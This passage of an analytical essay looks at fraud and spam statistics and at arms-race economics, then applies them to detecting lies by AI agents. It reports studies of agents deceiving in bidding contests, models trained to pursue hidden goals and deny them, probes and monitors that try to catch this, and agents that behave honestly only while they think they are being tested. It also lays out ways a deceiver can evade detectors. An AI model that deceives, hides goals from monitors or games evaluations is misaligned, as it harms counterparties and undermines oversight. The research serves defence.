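Criminals also took less from each card. The number of card fraud cases roughly doubled between 2016 and 2025, from 1.8 million to 3.8 million, while the average loss fell from about £340 to £158. UK Finance credits stronger authentication for the smaller losses. Scoring thresholds may also have contributed, if banks let more suspicious payments through when the amounts are small. Banks refund almost all such losses, but about twice as many people had to report a fraud and replace a card.

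### From the bank's system to the customer

European rules now require strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. The customer has to provide at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. In the European Economic Area (EEA), card payments with strong authentication have lower fraud rates than those without it, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. Card fraud rates were about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the EEA than when the payment was domestic. Strong authentication may not be compulsory outside the EEA, but other differences between domestic and foreign payments may explain some of the gap.

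For credit transfers, which send money directly from one account to another, payments with strong authentication had higher fraud rates than those without it. The EBA and ECB think this is probably because banks apply it to riskier or larger payments, so the comparison doesn't show that authentication makes transfers less safe. But authentication can't stop a fraud in which the real customer makes the payment.

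Some criminals get round these checks by targeting exempt payments, and others by manipulating customers into authenticating fraudulent transactions, as FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* reports. In Britain, criminals trick customers into revealing one-time passcodes, then use the codes to buy something or to add the card to a digital wallet. Payments from that wallet can look properly authenticated.

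A criminal can also leave the bank's security alone and persuade the customer to send money. Such manipulation accounted for more than half of the value of credit-transfer fraud in the EEA in 2024, and its share had risen sharply since 2023, as Payment Expert (2025) notes. These are the latest figures from the EBA and ECB and from UK Finance:

| | Value of fraud | Share of payment value | Change from previous year |
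|---|---|---|---|
| EEA, all payment types, 2024 | €4.2 billion | 0.002% | +17% |
| EEA, credit transfers, 2024 | €2.5 billion | 0.001% | +24% |
| EEA, cards, 2024 | €1.3 billion | 0.033% | +4% |
| UK, cards, 2025 | £594.9 million | 0.057% | +0.4% |

Credit transfers have a very low fraud rate because people and companies use them to move enormous sums. A transfer to a stranger selling a van is presumably much riskier than the average transfer.

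British losses to authorised fraud rose by 19 percent in 2025 to £576.4 million, while unauthorised losses fell by 5 percent to £703.4 million. Authorised fraud made up 45 percent of the total, up from 35 percent in 2020.

Criminals have also changed how they deceive customers. In a redirection scam, the victim wants to pay a real person or company, such as a solicitor, but the criminal supplies different account details. Banks can counter this by checking whether the account name matches the one the customer entered. Redirection scams accounted for more than half of authorised losses in 2020 but less than a quarter (£139 million) in 2025.

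The name check is much less useful when the criminal is the person the victim means to pay, as with a fake investment firm or a seller who never delivers. Losses to these scams rose by 35 percent in 2025 to £437 million. UK Finance says people who believe an investment is real are likely to pay despite warnings. Many of these scams also start with small payments, which don't look unusual. These payments become part of the customer's history, so later, larger payments to the same account look more normal. Romance scams averaged almost ten payments each.

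Labels for these scams arrive especially late. Some victims take years to realise that an investment or a relationship was fake, so many of the cases UK Finance counted in 2025 began in earlier years. A bank that trains a detector on these cases is training it partly on scammers' past methods.

### What anyone has counted about AI

Criminals can use AI to clone voices, fake images and write persuasive messages, but official statistics do not show how often they do. UK Finance classifies authorised fraud by scam type, payment type and the channel the customer used, such as a banking app. None of these categories records whether AI was used, and a victim may not know whether a person or a program wrote the messages.

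The strongest claims come from companies that sell fraud detection. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that criminals use AI to create convincing impersonations and to get past identity checks when opening accounts, but they don't count such cases. BioCatch's data from nine British financial institutions shows 62 percent more scam attempts in 2025, but this covers all scams, with or without AI. Confirmed cases of authorised fraud rose by only 7 percent. Both figures could be right, since banks and customers may have stopped many of the extra attempts, but the 62 percent figure doesn't measure how many people lost money.

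Other organisations also describe an effect without measuring it. Which?, a British consumer group, says AI has made scams more sophisticated than ever. In anecdotal feedback to Open Banking (2026), firms said fraud was becoming more sophisticated rather than fundamentally different.

British losses to scammers posing as the police or bank staff fell to £55.5 million in 2025, the lowest since at least 2020. If cloned voices were already causing large losses, one might expect to see them first in these scams. Losses in telephone banking, where some banks use software to recognise customers' voices, fell by 53 percent to £7.9 million. UK Finance considers the software effective but notes that fewer people now bank by telephone. Better controls could also have hidden an effect of AI on these figures. Losses to romance scams, where a program could easily keep up months of conversation, rose by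 23 percent.

The benefits of AI to banks are just as hard to isolate. Based on UK Finance's figures for prevented and successful card fraud, banks stopped about 61 percent of attempted fraud by value in 2016, 64 percent in 2022 and 69 percent in 2025. This is effectively a hit rate, and it has continued to improve since language models became widely available. But banks may not have counted every attempt, and the figures combine AI with every other defence. They also exclude the honest payments that banks refused, so the rate could have improved partly because banks became more suspicious.

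### Who pays for a missed scam

Banks have more reason to detect fraud if they bear the losses. In the EEA, customers bore about 85 percent of losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024, but only 38 percent of losses from card fraud. An EEA bank that prevents transfer fraud therefore mostly protects its customers' money rather than its own.

Since October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required payment firms to reimburse most consumers whom scammers trick into sending money within the UK. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim and lets firms deduct an excess of up to £100. Firms can refuse customers who were particularly careless. The PSR originally planned a £415,000 limit but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, as Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* explains.

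The change was greatest for receiving banks, which are well placed to notice, for example, that a new account is collecting money from many strangers. Suppose such a bank could prevent a £1,000 scam by spending £300 on checks. The checks would save it nothing if it bore none of the loss, but £500 if it bore half. Even then, it would have no financial reason to make a check that cost £700, although the check would prevent a £1,000 loss.

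The rule seems to have reduced authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, compared the first year of the rule with 2023. The monthly value of scams sent through the UK's main instant payment system fell by about 21 percent, equivalent to £73 million a year. Firms said the rule was an important reason they strengthened their controls.

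The rule's contribution to the fall is harder to measure because the rule applied to all firms at once, leaving no comparison group. Firms that previously had the most fraud saw the largest reductions. The PSR calls this a clear sign that the incentives are working, but a firm with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved anyway. The data may also exaggerate the fall, because victims had not yet noticed or reported every scam when Frontier Economics collected it in December 2025.

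UK Finance reported a 19 percent rise rather than a fall, but it counts scams by the date the bank closed the claim, while Frontier Economics counts them by the date the scam took place. An investment scam from 2023 that the victim reported in 2025 therefore adds to UK Finance's latest total. When Frontier Economics counted by claim date and left out investment scams, its data agreed with UK Finance's.

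Better controls and claims administration cost payment firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year. Subtracting this from the £73 million reduction in fraud leaves a benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The calculation does not include victims' distress or any fraud that moved elsewhere.

Some fraud may well have moved to payments the rule does not cover, such as international transfers, transfers between customers of the same bank and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Which? reports a sharp increase in scams that use international and same-bank transfers, and Frontier Economics also considers such a shift possible. If so, criminals would have moved to payments where banks have less to lose, as they did with chip cards.

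Reimbursement could also make customers careless, or tempt some to invent a scam and claim a refund. So far, the PSR (2026) has seen no sign that people are significantly less cautious. In the first 18 months, firms rejected only 3 percent of claims for lack of care, and returned 88 percent of the money lost in cases that the rule covers. The low rejection rate is weak evidence, because firms may not think small claims are worth disputing. Better evidence is that only 24 percent of consumers knew about the rule, so it can't have changed most people's behaviour.

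The rule places no liability on the companies through which scammers find their victims. Two-thirds of British cases in 2025 started online, and another 17 percent started by phone or text. UK Finance wants technology and telecommunications companies to contribute, which would save its own members money. But the platforms have a chance to detect scams before any payment reaches a bank. In one trial, UK Finance shared intelligence with a major platform, which then detected 30 percent more fraudulent adverts.

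## When an advantage in detection lasts

Between 2016 and 2025, fraud per pound spent on British cards fell by about a third, although criminals were adapting the whole time. In the spam contest that Dalvi and colleagues simulated, the filter's performance kept moving between two levels. In the van sale, a buyer with a weak detector ended up where it had started. Premise 4 depends on which of these outcomes follows when agents get a better detector:

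- **Lasting lead:** losses stay lower than before, even after both sides have adapted.
- **Cycle:** losses fall whenever the detector improves and rise again as deceivers adapt.
- **Cancelled gain:** losses return to their old level and stay there.

A detector's score on launch day doesn't show whether its advantage will last, fluctuate or disappear. Suppose agents in a market lose 100 a week to deception, and each of three detectors cuts this to 10 in its first week. Losses later settle at 40 with the first detector, swing between 10 and 80 with the second, and climb back to 100 with the third. The launch score is the same for all three because it measures the detector against deceivers who haven't yet responded to it.

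A test that covers only a short period can mislead. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) trained seven spam filters on old messages and tested them on later ones. Most of the filters did about equally well on a collection covering a few months, but on three collections covering roughly three to seven years, the filters designed for senders who adapt did better than the ordinary ones.

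Their own designs assume that the defender moves first. The designer sets the filter's word weights, and the sender sees them and alters its messages. The designer therefore looks for weights that will still work after the sender's best response. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. In one version, the filter leaves a wider safety margin around spam, so changing a few words doesn't get a message through. Unlike the spammer in Dalvi's test, this sender knows everything about the filter.

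The best version significantly outperformed an ordinary filter of the same type in 57 comparisons and lost in 5. But it barely beat a filter built on the assumption that the sender could not see it, winning 16 comparisons and losing 14. Each filter was trained on only 400 messages, and the advantage shrank with more training data. The spammers had also written their messages without knowing these filters, so the test shows how well the filters cope with years of change in spam, not with an opponent that targets them.

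### Who has more to lose

Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), proposed the life-dinner principle for a similar contest, between predators and prey. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal, so evolution should favour better escape more strongly than better pursuit. By this reasoning, an agent that could lose everything to one fraud should adapt faster than a fraudster who can try someone else.

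Unequal stakes can also favour the deceiver. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* notes that a parasite generally dies if its host defeats it, whereas a defeated host usually becomes somewhat less fit. A scammer with no other income is in the parasite's position. A defender's advantage can also be limited to some kinds of deception. Dawkins and Krebs note that birds are good at detecting cuckoo eggs in their nests but bad at detecting cuckoo nestlings.

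The life-dinner principle turns out to be fragile. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, tested it mathematically. Let *a* be how often a predator attacks, *p* the share of attacks that succeed, and *b* how much repeated failure shortens a predator's life. If both species face the same risk of dying from other causes, selection is stronger on the prey only when

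*b* < (*a* × *p*)² × (number of predators / number of prey).

With one attack per unit of time and a success rate of one half, *b* must be below 0.25 if the species are equally numerous, and below 0.025 if there are ten prey for every predator. At the second ratio, each prey animal meets a predator so rarely that a better defence makes little difference to how long it lives. Dawkins later called this the rare-enemy principle.

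Deceivers may be rare enemies too. Suppose one deceiver approaches each of 1,000 agents once a month and takes 20 dollars whenever it succeeds. A trick that raises its success rate by ten percentage points earns the deceiver another 2,000 dollars a month on average, while a detector that lowers the rate by ten points saves each agent only 2 dollars. If one company supplies the detector to all 1,000 agents, the total benefit it can charge for is also 2,000 dollars a month, but the deceiver then has only one detector to beat.

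In a second model, where predators and prey both evolve to run faster, McLean and colleagues found that the share of successful attacks often settles at an intermediate value. Both species keep getting faster, but the gap between their speeds stays the same. A steady loss rate in a market could therefore mean that neither side is trying, or that both are working hard. When prey greatly outnumbered predators, almost every attack could succeed, but the researchers found no case in which almost every attack failed.

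These models are only a guide to what to look for. They omit the drawbacks of running faster and keep the number of predators fixed, but a deceiver that stops making money can leave the market. Developers can also prepare for tricks that nobody has tried yet, which evolution can't do.

### Retraining a detector or raising the cost of an attempt

Suppose a newly trained detector catches 90 percent of deceptive attempts. As deceivers adapt, its hit rate falls by ten percentage points a week until it reaches 50 percent, and retraining restores it to 90. If the developer retrains the detector every two weeks, its hit rate is 90 percent in the first week and 80 in the second, an average of 85. If the developer retrains it every eight weeks, its hit rate is 50 percent for half of that time and averages 62.5.

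Now suppose an undetected attempt earns the deceiver 1 and every attempt costs it *c*. With a hit rate of *h*, the average profit per attempt is

(1 − *h*) − *c*.

Deception loses money when *h* is greater than 1 − *c*. If an attempt costs 0.1, the hit rate has to be above 90 percent, which even a fresh detector doesn't achieve. If an attempt costs 0.4, a hit rate above 60 percent is enough.

| Developer retrains the detector | Average hit rate | Deceiver's profit if an attempt costs 0.1 | Deceiver's profit if an attempt costs 0.4 |
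|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 90% | 0 | −0.30 |
| Every two weeks | 85% | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Every four weeks | 75% | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Every eight weeks | 62.5% | 0.275 | −0.025 |
| Never (in the long run) | 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 |

A developer that retrains every eight weeks could switch to every two weeks, but deception would still be worthwhile if each attempt reduced the deceiver's payoff by 0.1. Increasing that reduction to 0.4 would make deception not worthwhile, even if the developer kept retraining every eight weeks.

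When attempts are cheap, deceivers can also make up for a better detector by trying more often. Without a detector, 100 attempts succeed 100 times. If a detector catches 85 percent of attempts, deceivers need about 667 to succeed as often. If each success earns 1 and each attempt costs 0.1, they spend 67 and still make a profit of 33, so the victims may lose as much as before. At 0.4 per attempt, they would spend 267, far more than the 100 they earn.

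The averages apply to deceivers who attack at a constant rate. Deceivers who can tell when the detector is out of date can wait until then to attack. If the developer retrains every eight weeks and the cost is 0.4, they would earn 0.1 per attempt by attacking only in the last four weeks, when the hit rate is 50 percent. To prevent this, the developer would have to retrain at least every four weeks.

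How long an advantage in detection lasts depends on how quickly the hit rate falls, how soon retraining restores it, how many resources deceivers spend on an attempt, and how much they lose if it fails. Deceivers' access to the detector affects how quickly the hit rate falls, and how easily they can get a new identity affects how much they lose by failing. Facts that deceivers can't change keep the hit rate from falling below a certain level.

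### How quickly each side adapts

The loss of ten points a week is an invented figure, and real detectors get worse at very different rates. *MANTIS* (2025), a detector of malicious web domains, kept its precision within 3 percent for three weeks after training. *PP3D* (2025) caught 97.8 percent of scam web pages that its developers collected well after the training data, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. By contrast, the three detectors in *DRIFT* (2026), which look for domain names that malicious software generates automatically, missed far more of these names as the gap between training and testing grew to years.

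A detector can also get worse even when nobody is trying to fool it, so a falling score doesn't prove that deceivers have adapted. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracked a classifier that predicted how much engagement questions would attract on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Over 52 weeks, its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than random guessing. Retraining the classifier every 13 weeks kept the score much steadier.

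AI agents can adapt much faster than a human spammer. When Ying and colleagues allowed the bidders in their study to deceive, Qwen's share of contests won rose from 12 to 56 percent after it revised its instructions once, although better proposals may explain part of the increase. If the detector in the example lost ten points a day instead of ten a week, its average hit rate with retraining every two weeks would be 57 percent instead of 85.

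The detector's developer can automate retraining too, but needs to know which cases were deceptive. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested a detector of jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules, that retrained on its own judgements. With no new human labels, it did equally well whether it retrained weekly or monthly. Self-training was harder when the detector started with less labelled data and retrained less often. It might also fail against a new kind of lie, because a detector that mistook the lie for an honest statement would then train on that mistake. Correct labels may also arrive late, however fast the detector can retrain. The buyer of a van, for example, may not discover a lie about its condition until it breaks down.

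### Who can rehearse against whom

Deceivers adapt faster when they can practise. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools and modify them until no tool flags them. The spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiments needed 3,083 test messages to find good words against one filter. If each test were a real attempt costing 0.4, the search would cost more than 1,200. A deceiver with its own copy of the detector can practise unseen and pays only for computing time.

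A copy of the lie detector may be easy to get when the detector is an AI agent, because many agents run on the same few base models. If a buyer's agent detects lies by asking a popular model whether a message looks suspicious, a seller can test its messages on the same model first. To make this harder, the buyer could keep its exact instructions secret, limit how many offers a stranger may make, or refuse offers without giving reasons. The last two would also inconvenience honest sellers.

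Adding a detector built on another company's model helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each catches 70 percent of lies. If their errors are independent, together they catch 91 percent. If the correlation is 0.8, they catch only about 74 percent, and the second detector can still add false alarms.

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), as models become more capable, their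 mistakes become more similar.

None of these papers measured errors in lie detection, and the size of the problem is open to dispute. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the estimated similarity between models can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline for how independent models would behave. Independent models can still share errors on hard questions, just as two good students can both miss the hardest exam questions without copying from each other. A deceiver can exploit a shared weakness whatever its cause, so a buyer should test its detectors together on the same lies instead of assuming that different brands fail independently.

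Defenders can also rehearse, for instance by training a model to fool the detector, as in the prover-verifier games. This helps them most when they can try many attacks privately while the deceiver takes a risk with each test.

### What a failed attempt costs

Sending a message costs an AI agent almost nothing, so deterring deception in a market requires adding a cost. Brückner and Scheffer calculated how a sender would respond if altering messages cost more. When they made alterations 256 times as costly, the number of words the sender changed fell from about 32 per spam message to fewer than 2. Senders of legitimate mail changed few words however much it cost, because they and their recipients want the same thing.

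A fee on every attempt would also be a burden on honest agents. An honest seller making 0.2 per sale could not pay an extra 0.3 per offer. It is cheaper for honest agents if only flagged attempts cost something, like the penalty for a caught lie in the van sale. If the penalty is a deposit of *D*, the deceiver's average profit is

(1 − *h*) − *c* − *hD*.

If attempts cost 0.1 and the developer retrains every eight weeks, a deposit of just over 0.44 makes deception unprofitable on average. If it retrains every two weeks, 0.06 is enough. Accuracy still matters because a better detector allows a smaller deposit. With a false alarm rate of 2 percent, the larger deposit would cost honest agents about 0.009 per deal.

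Losing a reputation works like losing a deposit, but only if the agent can't easily get a new reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that builds up a good record, waits for a valuable enough deal, cheats, and returns under a new identity. An agent whose record would bring in future business worth 2 loses overall by cheating for a gain of 1, but it profits if it can replace the record for 0.3.

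Human markets have this problem too. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises work by Friedman and Resnick, who showed that when people can change names easily, others have to distrust newcomers. This deters cheats who keep starting again but also penalises every honest newcomer. Friedman and Resnick propose giving each participant one free identity that they can't replace.

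Enforcing one identity per participant is difficult. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants, for example to write its own recommendations. The computer scientist John Douceur showed that a system can't in general prevent this without a central authority to vouch for identities. Some systems require humans to prove they are unique, but *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that such proofs don't carry over to AI agents, whose abilities an operator can copy at almost no cost. It suggests relying on collateral, statements from operators or model fingerprinting.

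*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a verified person or organisation. A buyer can then ignore 50 glowing reviews if they all come from agents with the same owner. Like email authentication, this shows who is responsible for an agent but not whether it is honest. It also relies on the owner's identity, and an owner can still get new identities by setting up new companies.

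Another approach makes fake reviews expensive instead of banning fake identities. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a seller by tracing payments from the buyer's trusted network. Fake agents can pay one another, but this doesn't help them unless the payments connect to agents the buyer trusts. The researchers, who work for the payments company Circle, used 66 million transactions by AI agents. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 percent of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method. The transactions averaged only about 9 cents, so these results may not apply to larger sales, where attackers would have reason to try much harder.

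### Claims that an agent can check

Practice doesn't make a lie more believable to a buyer who can check it against independent records. In the bidding contests, a client with access to past delivery dates could have exposed the bidder that needed 21 days for a 14-day job, however well it had rewritten its proposal.

Suppose buyers can check half of all deceptive claims against records and still catch 95 percent of those, while their detector now catches only 50 percent of the other half. The overall hit rate is 72.5 percent. If each attempt costs 0.4, this deters deceivers who can't choose which kind of claim to make. But those who can choose will switch to claims that nobody can check, because deception is profitable when only 50 percent of it is caught. Buyers can limit this displacement by refusing to pay extra for a quality that the seller can't prove.

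Checking also requires a source that the deceiver doesn't control. If the seller writes the service records, checking the van against them shows only that the seller is consistent. Records also describe the past, so they can't show whether a seller will keep a promise.

### Reading the model instead of its messages

Anyone with access to a model's activations can look for signs of a lie that don't depend on its wording, as the probes in the Among Us experiments did. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a much larger collection of about 163,000 transcripts. They tested the probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their official one. On two sets of these tests, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' visible actions.

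The difference is larger when false alarms have to be rare. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe for the largest Qwen model beat a text monitor by 25 to 28 percentage points in the share of steps it flagged after the hidden task had begun. The probes also cost much less to run. But the researchers warn that false alarms may still be a problem in real use, because an agent takes so many steps.

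The probes are designed to detect statements the model believes to be false, not misleading truths. Their results also depend on what the model "believes" at the time. The researchers trained one model to promote a cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. A probe recognised 94 percent of these denials as lies. When the system described the customer as a free user, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2 percent of the same denials. The model may not have represented itself as having the hidden goal in that setting, so a test with only free users would have missed the hidden goal.

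Training to deceive might weaken the signal too. Ying and colleagues asked their bidders to judge their own statements. The bidders reported all of their deceptions when given neutral or honest advice, but when advised to deceive, Gemini reported only 67 percent and Qwen 70 percent. Nobody ran probes on these models, so it isn't clear whether they had stopped representing the statements as false or had only stopped reporting them as false.

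Hollinsworth and colleagues tested existing models and some that they or others had trained to hide a goal. They did not let deceivers adapt to the probes over many rounds, so for premise 4 their results are launch-day scores. They also published the data and the probes, which helps honest operators use them but lets deceivers with the same open models practise on them. Probes are most likely to give a lasting advantage when an operator or auditor controls both the model and the probe, and the agent's owner can't tamper with either.

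### Where the comparison with spam and fraud fails

Email providers and card networks see millions of cases, so they can notice when the same message or account turns up in many places. Two agents negotiating in private may leave no such pattern. A deceiver could write a different lie for each partner and make its money from a single large deal. A per-message fee that would ruin a spammer who makes one sale per 12 million messages would barely reduce this deceiver's profit.

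Spam filters and fraud models also can't commit the offences they detect, so their long records provide no evidence on whether learning to spot lies makes an agent a better liar. Agent markets may not have an institution like a bank, which can freeze money, block an account and share the loss. Without one, agents would lack the measures that did most to raise costs for the sellers behind spam.

In other respects, AI agents are easier to police than human criminals. An operator can record everything an agent does, and an auditor with a copy of a seller's agent can put it through thousands of simulated sales before it meets a real buyer, which no bank can do with a customer. But the auditor has to make the simulation convincing, because an agent that recognises a test may be honest only until the test is over. In the replication of the AISI incident, the model often concluded that its targets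 were not real.
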